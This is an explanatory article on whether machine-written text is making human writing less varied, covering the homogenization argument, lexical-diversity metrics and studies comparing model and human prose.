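# Loss of linguistic diversity through machine-written text: the argument, the evidence, and the effects on education, accessibility and cultural preservation

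## The argument that machine-written text will narrow language

Linguistic diversity is the range of words, grammar, rhetorical structures, dialects and languages that a population uses in writing and speech. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have begun to draft, correct and translate text with large language models, programs that produce fluent prose on request. Some linguists, psychologists and computer scientists expect this to make people's writing more alike, which researchers call homogenization. They also expect it to harm people learning to write, disabled people, and communities whose dialect or language has little presence in print. The argument has several steps, and each could be true or false without the others.

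Take an invented example. A man in the west of Ireland writes a few lines about his grandmother for a parish newsletter:

> My granny never wrote a recipe down in her life. You'd ask her how much flour and she'd say, till it's right. I'm after making her soda bread for the fourth time this week and it's wrong yet, but it's close.

He pastes this into a chatbot, asks it to polish the English, and gets back something like this:

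> My grandmother never wrote down her recipes. When I asked about measurements, she would tell me to add flour until it felt right. I have made her soda bread four times this week. I haven't perfected it yet, but each loaf brings me a little closer to her.

The new version is clear and correct, and most editors would accept it. But it drops "I'm after making", an Irish English construction, borrowed from Irish, that means "I have just made". It also drops the granny's own words, the two-word sentence and the dog, and replaces them with a sentiment about closeness that he didn't write.

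Suppose a woman in Pune writes about her own grandmother's pickles, in Indian English and with a long, courteous opening, and asks for the same polish. If the worry is justified, her revised text will sound much like his. Someone who read only one of the two texts would not notice the loss, because what is lost is the difference between them. Examples like these call for caution, because the changes may come from the wording of a particular request rather than from machine rewriting itself. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how models revise personal narratives, examines this question. If the man had asked only for spelling corrections, the detail about his dog might have stayed in.

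### Why people write differently

Some of the variation is within one person's writing. Linguists call the style suited to a situation a register. The same woman writes "father" on a visa form and "dad" in a text message, and she writes lab reports in a different style from eulogies.

A dialect is a form of a language used in a region or social group, with its own vocabulary and grammar. Schools and official print use one form, the standard variety (Standard American English, for instance), which many people take for the language itself. Linguists regard the non-standard varieties as equally complex and complete. The Irishman's "after making", for example, follows a rule that a learner could get wrong. The standard variety's advantages are prestige and reach.

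A writer's first language leaves traces in their prose too. Someone who grew up with Russian, which has no articles, may keep dropping "the" in English for decades. The first language can also affect the order of an argument, such as whether the writer states the thesis at once or arrives at it late. The applied linguist Robert Kaplan named the study of these differences contrastive rhetoric in 1966, and later researchers widened it to include social setting and purpose as well as culture.

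Temperament also affects how people write. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) gives the example of extroverts, who use more words about people, social life and family in personal essays. These are all tendencies, and two sisters from one village can write quite differently.

### How a language model comes to have a style

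Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the program reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* illustrates the task with "Mary had a little", which nearly everyone will complete with "lamb". To write, the program predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and is not yet trained to answer questions. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives a base model the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

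A model's output therefore depends heavily on its training text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, explains that patterns overrepresented in the training text become overrepresented in the output. Companies mostly keep the make-up of that text private. Dolma, a published corpus of three trillion tokens, draws 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer on Schneier on Security, points out that such collections leave out nearly all unscripted conversation. Models do learn from film and television dialogue, but that dialogue is scripted.

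Prediction need not narrow language, because a model that learned the exact proportions of its training text, and drew its words in those proportions, would use rare constructions as often as the writers of that text did. One source of narrowing is the skew in what developers collect. Another is the software that picks each word from the model's list of probabilities, which usually favours likely words to keep the text coherent. Suppose writers choose one phrasing 90% of the time and a rival phrasing 10%. A low "temperature", the setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely words, can square those odds from 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, so the rival appears about 1% of the time. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, calls the many rare forms of a language its "tail" and argues that current models tend to prune it.

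The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers begin with instruction tuning: they show the model many requests paired with good answers. (People often stretch that name to the whole stage, and a model described as "instruction-tuned" has usually been through the later steps too.) Next, developers collect comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In Lambert's example the request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer has the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other has people building a special rocket. From thousands of such choices a separate program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that likely winners score higher. The gap between two scores gives the chance that the higher one wins:

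P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from other AI systems, though the method is still called "human feedback".

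This could flatten style because each answer is scored separately, so training doesn't reward the model for varying its writing from one answer to the next. If raters slightly prefer a tidy paragraph with a warm last line, the tuned model can learn to write that way almost always, and only the penalty limits this. But in Lambert's example, raters who choose the special rocket teach the model to fit its register to a child. The same procedure can therefore teach the model to vary its style between situations while reducing variety within each one.

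### One model, many writers

Earlier technologies also pushed people towards common forms. Vanmassenhove writes that the printing press helped to fix spelling and grammar and raised dominant dialects over others, and that spell-checkers favored the forms they recognized. In this view, a language model differs from those tools because it composes language rather than storing, spreading or correcting it.

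A style guide settles a list of questions, such as where commas go and whether to write "percent" or "%", and leaves the writer to choose everything else. A teacher influences far more than that, but only for one group of pupils, and other teachers have different habits. Sourati and colleagues add that each person must absorb and adapt the ways of reasoning that schools and books pass on, and that this adapting produces differences. A chatbot, by contrast, delivers a finished paragraph. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) compares the two kinds of exposure from a linguist's perspective. People ordinarily pick up language from many separate speakers and authors, but users of one model, even if they are strangers, all draw from a single set of preferences, and an update to the model can change those preferences for everyone at once.

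Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, turn the idea into mathematics. They treat a writer's style as a set of proportions, that is, how often the writer uses each available form. After every session with the chatbot the style shifts:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style

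Here α is how fast a writer adapts, and λ is the strength of the pressure to conform, which may come from reviewers, employers or readers. Each writer eventually settles at the target, whatever the speed. Suppose Ann naturally opens 20% of her sentences with "and" or "but", Ben 2%, and the chatbot 1%. With λ at one half, Ann ends at 10.5% and Ben at 1.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 points to 9. With λ at 1 the gap disappears, and with λ at 0 both keep their own styles however often they use the chatbot.

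If the developer retrains the chatbot on what Ann and Ben now write, counting both equally, the chatbot's rate rises to 11%. Ann settles at 15.5% and Ben at 6.5%, so they are still 9 points apart. In the model, retraining shifts the common norm, while the pressure to conform determines how closely writers cluster around it. If each writer has a personal chatbot that learns from that writer's own text, distinct styles can survive. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Thejaswi and colleagues illustrate them with simulated writers, so they don't show how large λ is among real writers.

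### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that machine-written text will narrow language, and that people will be worse off for it, needs five claims.

1. **Machine text varies less than the human text it replaces.** The comparison is with what people would otherwise have written in the same place. Form letters were much alike already; personal essays were not.
2. **Enough writing passes through models to matter.** *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the number of users at over a billion, with writing, editing and generating ideas as the most common use. How much of the text in circulation this amounts to is a separate question.
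3. **People's own language moves towards the models' language, and the effect feeds back.** Without this, documents could grow uniform while the people who sign them go on talking and thinking in their own forms. With it, even people who avoid chatbots pick up the habits, and their writing goes into the training of later models.
4. **The lost variation was useful to learners, disabled people and communities.** A dislike of bland prose is not enough here. Somebody has to lose an ability, a signal or an inheritance.
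5. **Nothing offsets or corrects the loss.** Possible correctives include personalized models, new slang, school rules, and a growing taste for prose that sounds human.

The argument fails if machine text turns out to be as varied as the writing it displaces. If the lost variation was of no use to anyone, language may still narrow, but there would be no reason to mind. The claim about correctives is a matter of degree, because language still narrows if people restore only some of what was lost.

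### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The fullest statement of this argument is an opinion paper by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani of the University of Southern California, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. It draws on other people's studies and the group's own earlier work, and it covers people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. The paper argues that variation in expression carries information about who people are, and that language models reduce this variation. Models learn from text that overrepresents dominant languages and outlooks, and training amplifies the imbalance, so their outputs drift towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy, highly educated people. According to the paper, users who absorb those outputs converge on the same norms, and their writing becomes data for the next model.

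Sourati and colleagues say less about who would be harmed, but they give one example. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may show early signs in their writing, such as missing articles and auxiliary verbs, repetition and misspellings. A chatbot that corrects these could remove a clue that a doctor needs. The group's earlier empirical paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), adds hiring assessments and cultural preservation to what is at stake. Sourati told the university's news service, in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that people who never use chatbots would still feel pressure to match the people around them.

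The paper also concedes that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand each other. It grants that a standard language can shield speakers of non-standard dialects from bias, since a prejudiced employer can infer less about the writer from a letter without dialect, and that text revealing less about its author is harder to use for surveillance. These concessions bear on the claim that the lost variation was useful, because some of it was useful for discrimination and surveillance.

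Others share the worry. Vanmassenhove focuses on grammar and rare word forms across languages. Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student working with Dehghani, told USC Dornsife that chatbots now help determine what sounds polite or clear. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that she does her best not to read any synthetic text.

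Skeptics object to different steps in the argument. In *Language models and language change*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott questions the intuition that machine text varies less because a model is like one person, and a million people write more varied text than one does. He notes that a model is trained on far more text than any individual reads, that users can prompt it in countless ways, and that a million people on one internet forum may already sound alike. He also sketches an opposite future, in which everyone develops a private idiom and relies on a chatbot to translate. Still, he would bet on homogenization, because most people use one of a handful of models and few ask them for variety.

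There are doubts about the cause and timing of any narrowing. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Tom Juzek, a computational linguist at Florida State University, complains that people jump to conclusions when causality is very hard to show. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) argues that the traces first languages leave in scientific English began to fade before chatbots arrived. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) argues that the predicted convergence mostly did not appear in 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction.

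Han objects to the claim that people's own language will follow the models'. The objection builds on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of language change, in which each speaker assembles a personal version of the language by selecting from the forms they encounter. Chatbots change how often people encounter a form, but people still do the selecting. In the sequence Han describes, a form that chatbots favor spreads, becomes conspicuous, starts to sound "AI-like", and may then drop out of use because people avoid it.

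*Dialects for Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that communities could deliberately keep inventing slang and constructions faster than developers can retrain their models. Thejaswi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people will correct the loss of diversity so readily. A writer who conforms benefits from clear, fluent prose, while much of the value of a distinctive style goes to other people, who enjoy the variety without giving the writer anything in return. Writers who each make a sensible choice can therefore end up more alike than any of them wanted.

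## How linguistic diversity is defined and measured

Researchers measure different things and call all of them diversity. Two teams can therefore study the same essays and reach opposite results on whether machine text varies less than human text, without either making a mistake.

The term "linguistic diversity" has at least four meanings. It can mean the variety of words within a single text or how much writers differ from one another. It can also mean the variety of ideas in a population, another concern of Sourati and colleagues, or the number of living languages. Vanmassenhove's worry about what multilingual models do to rare forms is closest to this last meaning.

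The argument that machine-written text will narrow language is mainly about differences between writers. It concerns differences between languages only because small communities may stop writing theirs altogether. The argument doesn't depend on a loss of ideas, because the form of writing can become more uniform while its content stays the same, though losing ideas would make the outcome worse. When models polished people's texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the original, yet the texts generally became more alike in complexity.

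The variety of words within each text can even rise while writers grow more alike. Suppose three guests at a wedding each write ten words about it:

> Rain, rain, more rain, and mud, mud, and wet socks.

> The dog ate the cake, the whole cake, the brute.

> We danced till dawn, we did, danced till we dropped.

Each guest uses six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. No two guests share a word, so the group uses eighteen in all. Then each of them asks a chatbot for something more polished, and all three get the same sentence:

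> It was a memorable day, and a day to cherish.

This sentence has eight different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.8. Each guest's text is now more varied than before, but the group as a whole uses eight different words instead of eighteen, and the dog is no longer mentioned. Real changes are much milder, but Sourati and colleagues found the same pattern in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, average scores for vocabulary and complexity rose while the differences between texts shrank.

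### Variety within one text

The figure of 0.6 is a type-token ratio. A token is any word in the text, and a type is a different word:

type-token ratio = types ÷ tokens

Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven words in total (tokens) and five distinct forms (types). Counting by dictionary entry gives six, because the verb is listed under "see" and the tool under "saw". Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a word before they compare the vocabulary of different texts.

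Length causes more trouble for the ratio of different words to total words, because a long text has to reuse words like "the" and "of", and new words appear more and more slowly. Covington (2008), in *Text Statistics*, notes that a 2,000-word text does not have twice the vocabulary of a 1,000-word text, and calls the ratio badly conceived. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Donald Trump spoke 8,064 words, 1,184 of them different, and Joe Biden spoke 6,729, with 1,193 different. Trump's ratio was 0.147 and Biden's was 0.177, a gap of 17%, but part of that gap exists only because Trump spoke for longer. Labbé and colleagues estimated that Trump would have used 1,062 different words in a speech of Biden's length, 11% fewer than Biden. Chatbots and people also often write at different lengths, so comparing their raw ratios can make a difference in length look like a difference in style.

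One common correction is the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, which Covington helped to devise. Software works out the ratio for words 1 to 100, then for words 2 to 101, and so on to the end, and averages the results. For a text of N words and a window of n words:

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₍N−n+1₎) ÷ (n × (N − n + 1))

Here V₁ is the number of different words in the first window, V₂ the number in the next, and so on. Scores are comparable only if researchers use the same window length, and some use 50 words while others use 500.

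Bestgen shows in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* that words near the beginning and end of a text count for less because they fall into fewer windows. With a window of three words, the windows in "Well, no, no, no, no" contain 2, 1 and 1 different words, so MATTR is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. If "well" moves to the middle, every window contains 2 different words and the score rises to 0.67. MATTR also ignores repeated words that are too far apart to share a window.

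Bestgen prefers an index that averages the ratio over every possible sample of n words from the whole text, which gives every word equal weight. Labbé and colleagues object to random samples because words cluster by subject. Speakers mostly name countries when discussing foreign policy, for example. A random sample draws words from every topic, so it contains more different words than a continuous passage of the same length. In Trump's half of that debate, the random method overestimated the vocabulary by more than 10% around the middle. Labbé and colleagues correct for this by treating 27% of Trump's vocabulary as tied to particular subjects.

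Another correction, the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), records how far a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. Software reads from the first word and recalculates the type-token ratio after each one. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the software marks the end of a stretch and starts afresh. It then does the same backwards from the last word:

MTLD = ½ × (N ÷ F₁ + N ÷ F₂)

F₁ is the number of stretches going forwards and F₂ the number going backwards. A 300-word text with six stretches forwards and five backwards scores ½ × (50 + 60), or 55. A higher score means a more varied vocabulary. The score is unstable for very short texts, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, applies it only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient.

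Readers notice more than repetition. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, score each essay on six measures, including how evenly the writer uses the available words, how many words share a meaning, and how soon a word is repeated. ChatGPT's essays scored as more diverse than people's on all six. But none of the measures compares one essay with another, so a model could score highest on all six while writing nearly the same essay each time.

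### Differences between texts

A researcher can give every text a score and then measure how spread out the scores are. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Three essays that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06. If the scores become 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, the mean rises to 0.75 and the variance falls to about 0.002.

Sourati and colleagues build their score from five features: the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same, how unpredictable the word choice is, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For example, the subject and verb are next to each other in "the dog barked" but six places apart in "the dog that my aunt had brought barked".

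Variance shows convergence only in the feature that the score measures. All three wedding guests had a ratio of 0.6 before using the chatbot and 0.8 after, so the variance of their ratios was zero both times, and a researcher who relied on it would report no change. Text length also affects variance, because the ratio and the count of single-use words both depend on it. A set of texts can therefore lose variance just by becoming more equal in length.

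Other measures compare the texts directly. Covington explains one of them, cosine similarity, with three short texts about animals. Text 1 mentions tigers 4 times and elephants 2 times, text 2 has 6 and 4, and text 3 has 1 and 5. Each pair of counts marks a point on a graph, and texts with similar proportions lie in similar directions from zero:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

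Texts 1 and 2 score 0.99, and texts 1 and 3 score 0.61. The formula extends to thousands of words. Any two of the original wedding notes score 0, and any two of the polished ones score 1. (Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure, compares two whole tables of word frequencies.)

Covington offers cosine similarity as a way to find texts on the same subject, which makes it hard to use for measuring style, because fifty essays about tigers will score as similar however differently people write them. Researchers often deal with this by comparing texts that answer the same prompt and by using more than one kind of similarity. Rouge-L scores the words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close they are in meaning. Guo, Shang and Clavel likewise assess vocabulary, sentence construction and meaning in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of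 Large Language Models*.

Sample size and boilerplate text can also distort counts of shared phrases. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* counts four-word sequences that recur across different papers. The study uses only the first 2,000 words of 25 papers from each year, because a larger sample contains more matches by chance. The publisher's copyright notice, which appears on the first page of many papers and more often in some years than in others, produced a false decline in shared phrasing until the researchers removed it.

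Grammar depends less on subject, since people use pronouns and past tenses whatever they write about. In the 1980s the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features in several hundred English texts and looked for groups of features that rise and fall together, which he called dimensions. One dimension runs from involved language, full of contractions, "I", "you" and verbs like "think", to informational language, full of nouns, long words and prepositions. To place a text on it, a researcher counts each feature per 1,000 words and works out how many standard deviations the count is above or below the average of a reference collection. The researcher then adds the figures for the involved features and subtracts those for the informational ones. Conversation scores high and official documents score low. If chatbots vary their register less than people do, their personal letters and reports should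 be closer together on this scale than people's are.

Sourati and colleagues also test how well a program can guess something about the writer. They trained classifiers on people's original texts to predict traits such as age and gender, and then gave the same classifiers versions that a model had rewritten. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision (of the people the program put in a group, the share who belonged there) and recall (of the people in the group, the share it found):

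F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 scores need to be compared with what random guessing would achieve. In speeches from the US Congress, F1 for age fell from 0.351 to 0.260 after rewriting. Guessing scores 0.244, so the classifiers lost about 85% of their advantage over chance. F1 for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623 against a baseline of 0.495, a loss of a little over a third of the advantage. The rewriting therefore hid age far more thoroughly than gender, although the raw drops were similar. The test may overstate both losses, because the classifiers learned their cues from the original texts, and classifiers trained on rewritten texts might find others.

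### A million authors and one model

Trott asks readers to imagine two collections of text of equal size, one written by a million people and the other by a single person. Most would expect the million people's text to vary more. Trott doubts that a language model can be treated like the single person in this comparison, because models are trained on a broad range of text and can be prompted in many ways. The comparison is also between many people and one model, so it gives no reason to think that a model varies less than a single person does.

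The thought experiment shows that the answer isn't obvious, but it concerns what a model could write. If a million people paste in a paragraph and type "make this sound better", it hardly matters how many other styles the model could have produced.

Trott sets out two rival predictions. Under the homogenization hypothesis, people converge on a shared set of expressions and language changes more slowly. Under what he calls the nova hypothesis, language splinters into many small varieties, each tuned to one user or one model. He had sketched both in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in *Could language models change language?*, where he imagined that each person might have a personal model. If those models only helped people write, the splintering would stay mild, because readers would still have to understand the result. If they also translated incoming messages, writers would have little reason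 to make themselves clear to anyone else, and their language could diverge much further. He also allowed for less dramatic outcomes, in which developers retrain models often enough to keep pace with users, or work email becomes uniform while other registers keep changing.

The two predictions differ on any measure that compares writers. Convergence would make people's texts more similar and their authors harder to identify, while splintering would do the opposite. MATTR and MTLD can't distinguish the two, because each text could have a rich vocabulary in either case.

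### The choice of human comparison

How diverse a model's writing appears depends on the human writing it is compared with. Suppose that pairs of texts from a model have an average similarity of 0.25. The model looks monotonous compared with novelists, whose texts average 0.10, but varied compared with members of one hobby forum, whose texts average 0.30.

In a 2024 study that Trott reviews, researchers counted "syntactic templates", which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template. Models used templates far more often than people did in film summaries, but the gap was smaller for summaries of medical research. Trott suggests that this may be because people's medical summaries are already formulaic. The film summaries alone would make a much stronger case for homogenization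 than the medical summaries alone.

The choice of human writers to compare against doesn't always matter. Kendro and colleagues gave the same essay question to 240 writers, half of them native English speakers, with educations ranging from high school to a doctorate. The eight groups of writers did not differ reliably on six measures of lexical diversity, so it made little difference which group served as the human baseline. That result covers only the vocabulary of single essays on one question, and it may not hold for dialect or the structure of an argument.

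Comparisons over time also have to account for trends that predate chatbots. In the computer science abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied, variance was already falling before ChatGPT, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that existing decline to chatbots. The study of CHI papers addresses this by measuring the shift from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026 and ranking it against 37 earlier shifts of the same kind. This shows whether the recent change is unusual for the conference, though an unusual change could still have a cause other than chatbots. Ideally, researchers would compare published writing with what the same people would have written in the same years without a model, but nobody can collect that text. Experiments come closer by assigning some people a chatbot and others none, but they usually cover only a single short task.

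## Whether machine-written text is itself less varied

Studies of machine-written text mostly report how far it differs from human writing, but text can differ from human writing without being less varied. If a chatbot doubled the number of abstract nouns in everyone's prose, for example, the new texts would differ from one another at least as much as the old ones did. Machine-written text reduces variety only if the texts are more alike than the human texts they replace. Some studies measure this directly, while others measure only how far the average has moved.

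### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 human-written English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, spoken word such as podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They then gave a model the first passage, asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. This design suits the question because the human passage is the text that the machine's version would replace.

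They tested six models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, each as a base model and an instruction-tuned one. They dropped every text that any of the six refused to continue or cut short, leaving 8,290 texts. Software then counted 66 of Biber's features in each passage.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "She baked every morning, never measuring the flour", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", at 2.1 times the human rate. It used "that" clauses as sentence subjects ("That she never measured surprised nobody") 2.6 times as often as humans did, and passives with no agent ("the flour was sifted") about half as often. This made its prose dense and noun-heavy, even when the opening passage came from informal speech.

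GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations and "amidst" in 27%. People use these words mostly in fiction, whereas GPT-4o used them across genres. This bears on variety more directly than the grammar does, because registers grow more alike when a word that people keep for one of them appears in all of them.

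The grammatical rates are averages. They put GPT-4o's writing in a different place from people's and leave open how widely it spreads around that place. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, come closer to an answer. They used the same split-text design with 16 models in English and Czech, from davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. They placed every text on Biber's dimensions and measured each model's shift against the drift that occurs within a single human text:

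shift on one dimension = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (second human part − first human part)

The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts on each dimension, so shifts of 3 and 4 combine to 5. In English, most models moved texts from involved towards informational language, and all moved them towards explicit reference, which means spelling things out instead of relying on words like "here" and "then". The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its output for them fell at nearly the same point on two dimensions, although the human originals were spread out. This is narrowing in the strict sense, but it affected only part of the collection.

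The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The scores are not directly comparable, because the Czech one combines eight dimensions and the English one six, and each is measured against its own collection of texts. But some models missed the human style on all eight Czech dimensions, while no model missed it on every English dimension, and others could not write usable Czech. The English results are therefore probably the favorable case.

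### Stories

Fiction is a harder test, since nobody expects two people to write the same story. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story using five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt a thousand times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a version of OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, all available in April 2026. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, mostly names and occupations. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a "keeper" in 48.1% and somebody named Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels.

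The four models are small, chosen because they were cheap to run, but Hamilton and Mimno observed that larger models in the same families write similar stories. The simplicity of the prompt is a more serious limitation. Someone who types "Write a story" gives the model no details, while a parent asking for a bedtime story will usually supply some, such as a child's name. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts but did not study it. In an older test, described in *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 received the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka and continued it 100 times. The continuations still repeated details such as a bakery, even though the prompt gave the model more to work with.

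*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with machine-written ones. A model worked out a writing prompt from each published story, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote stories from the prompts. Including the originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 5,000 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. The narrator explained the theme outright in 77% of the machine-written stories and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the machine-written stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of the human ones.

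The team also measured how spread out the stories were by converting each one into coordinates and calculating its distance from the center of its own group. The average distance was 33.2 for the human stories and 27.4 for the models' stories, so the human stories were about a fifth more scattered. The human story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8% of the prompts, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

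Some of that gap comes from the study's design. The models worked from a summary, so the human story could contain oddities that the prompt had left out. Editors had also picked the human stories for anthologies, which set a high standard for comparison. Even so, a gap of a fifth is far less extreme than half of all stories containing a lighthouse. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that much of the sameness comes from prompts that specify little.

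### Instruction tuning as a cause

The base and tuned versions of a Llama model learned from the same text in the first stage of training, so comparing them is a fair test of whether tuning causes these habits. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions had several of GPT-4o's habits, including the participial clauses and the nominalizations. The overused words followed the same pattern. Size mattered much less than tuning, and small and large versions of a model wrote in similar styles. A simple classifier could tell the tuned models' writing from human writing with better than 90% accuracy in most cases, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models.

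Milička and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a much larger Llama. In English, text from the base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the human continuation about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. Davinci-002 also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most of the tuned models failed. Sampling temperature had no systematic effect on the dimension scores, so the software's tendency to pick likely words cannot explain much of this shift.

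Base models show the same habits less strongly than tuned models, so skewed training text cannot be the whole cause. Tuning also contributes, perhaps because raters judge each answer separately. Reinhart and colleagues cannot say whether the raters' taste or the choice of practice tasks matters more, because companies do not publish their tuning methods in enough detail.

Hamilton and Mimno could examine OLMo 3 more closely because its developers publish the training data. The eleven words were rare in the text of the first stage. Of the 78,958 stories used in tuning, 3,053 (just under 4%) contained any of them. The share rose as tuning went on, from 3.0% of stories in the sample answers to 8.0% in the answers that raters preferred, and then to 10.9% in the last stage. A small minority of examples seems to have set the model's default. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that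 tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse as the safe choice.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) present evidence that tuning is not the origin of this lack of variety. They followed two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each step of tuning. Answers to the same open-ended question were already very similar after the first step, in which a model learns from sample answers, and the later steps added little to the similarity. They then tuned a base Llama 3.1 on about a thousand samples, including thirty metaphors that taught the model the form of a metaphor but covered none of the test topics. On four of the five topics, the tuned model still tended to use one particular image.

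Fortier and colleagues next tried to change which metaphors the model favored. When they added one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. It began to use the sandwich comparison only after they added five to seven copies of the example. But a single example of an image the model already favored made that image much more common. The researchers conclude that tuning amplifies existing preferences and rarely creates new ones.

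The researchers also found these preferences in models that had never been tuned. When the base Llama completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", its images varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

These results concern ideas in five kinds of metaphor, so they do not overturn the findings on grammar, and both could be true. A base model that continues a page of human prose takes its style from that page, while the same model in the role of a helpful assistant repeats the same few choices. Tuning would then make that role permanent. A result from Milička and colleagues points the same way. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long set of instructions that once told ChatGPT how to behave, its style became closer to that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its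 own style under a short instruction. Nobody has yet tested this explanation as a whole. If it is right, more varied tuning examples would help less than one might hope.

### Whether different models write alike

If models produced very different text from one another, a population that used several of them would keep much of its variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this with three standard creativity tests. One asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork, another for a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and the third for ten unrelated nouns. They gave the tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based the main comparison on seven models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

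A model's answers were about as original as a person's, but the models' answers resembled one another far more than people's did. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning and 1 means unrelated, two people's lists of uses were 0.738 apart on average and two models' lists were 0.459 apart. When the researchers kept only one-word answers, the gap shrank to 0.850 for people against 0.708 for models, so the wording and length of answers account for part of it. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their figure from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Answers from five Llama models were hardly more alike than answers from rival companies' models.

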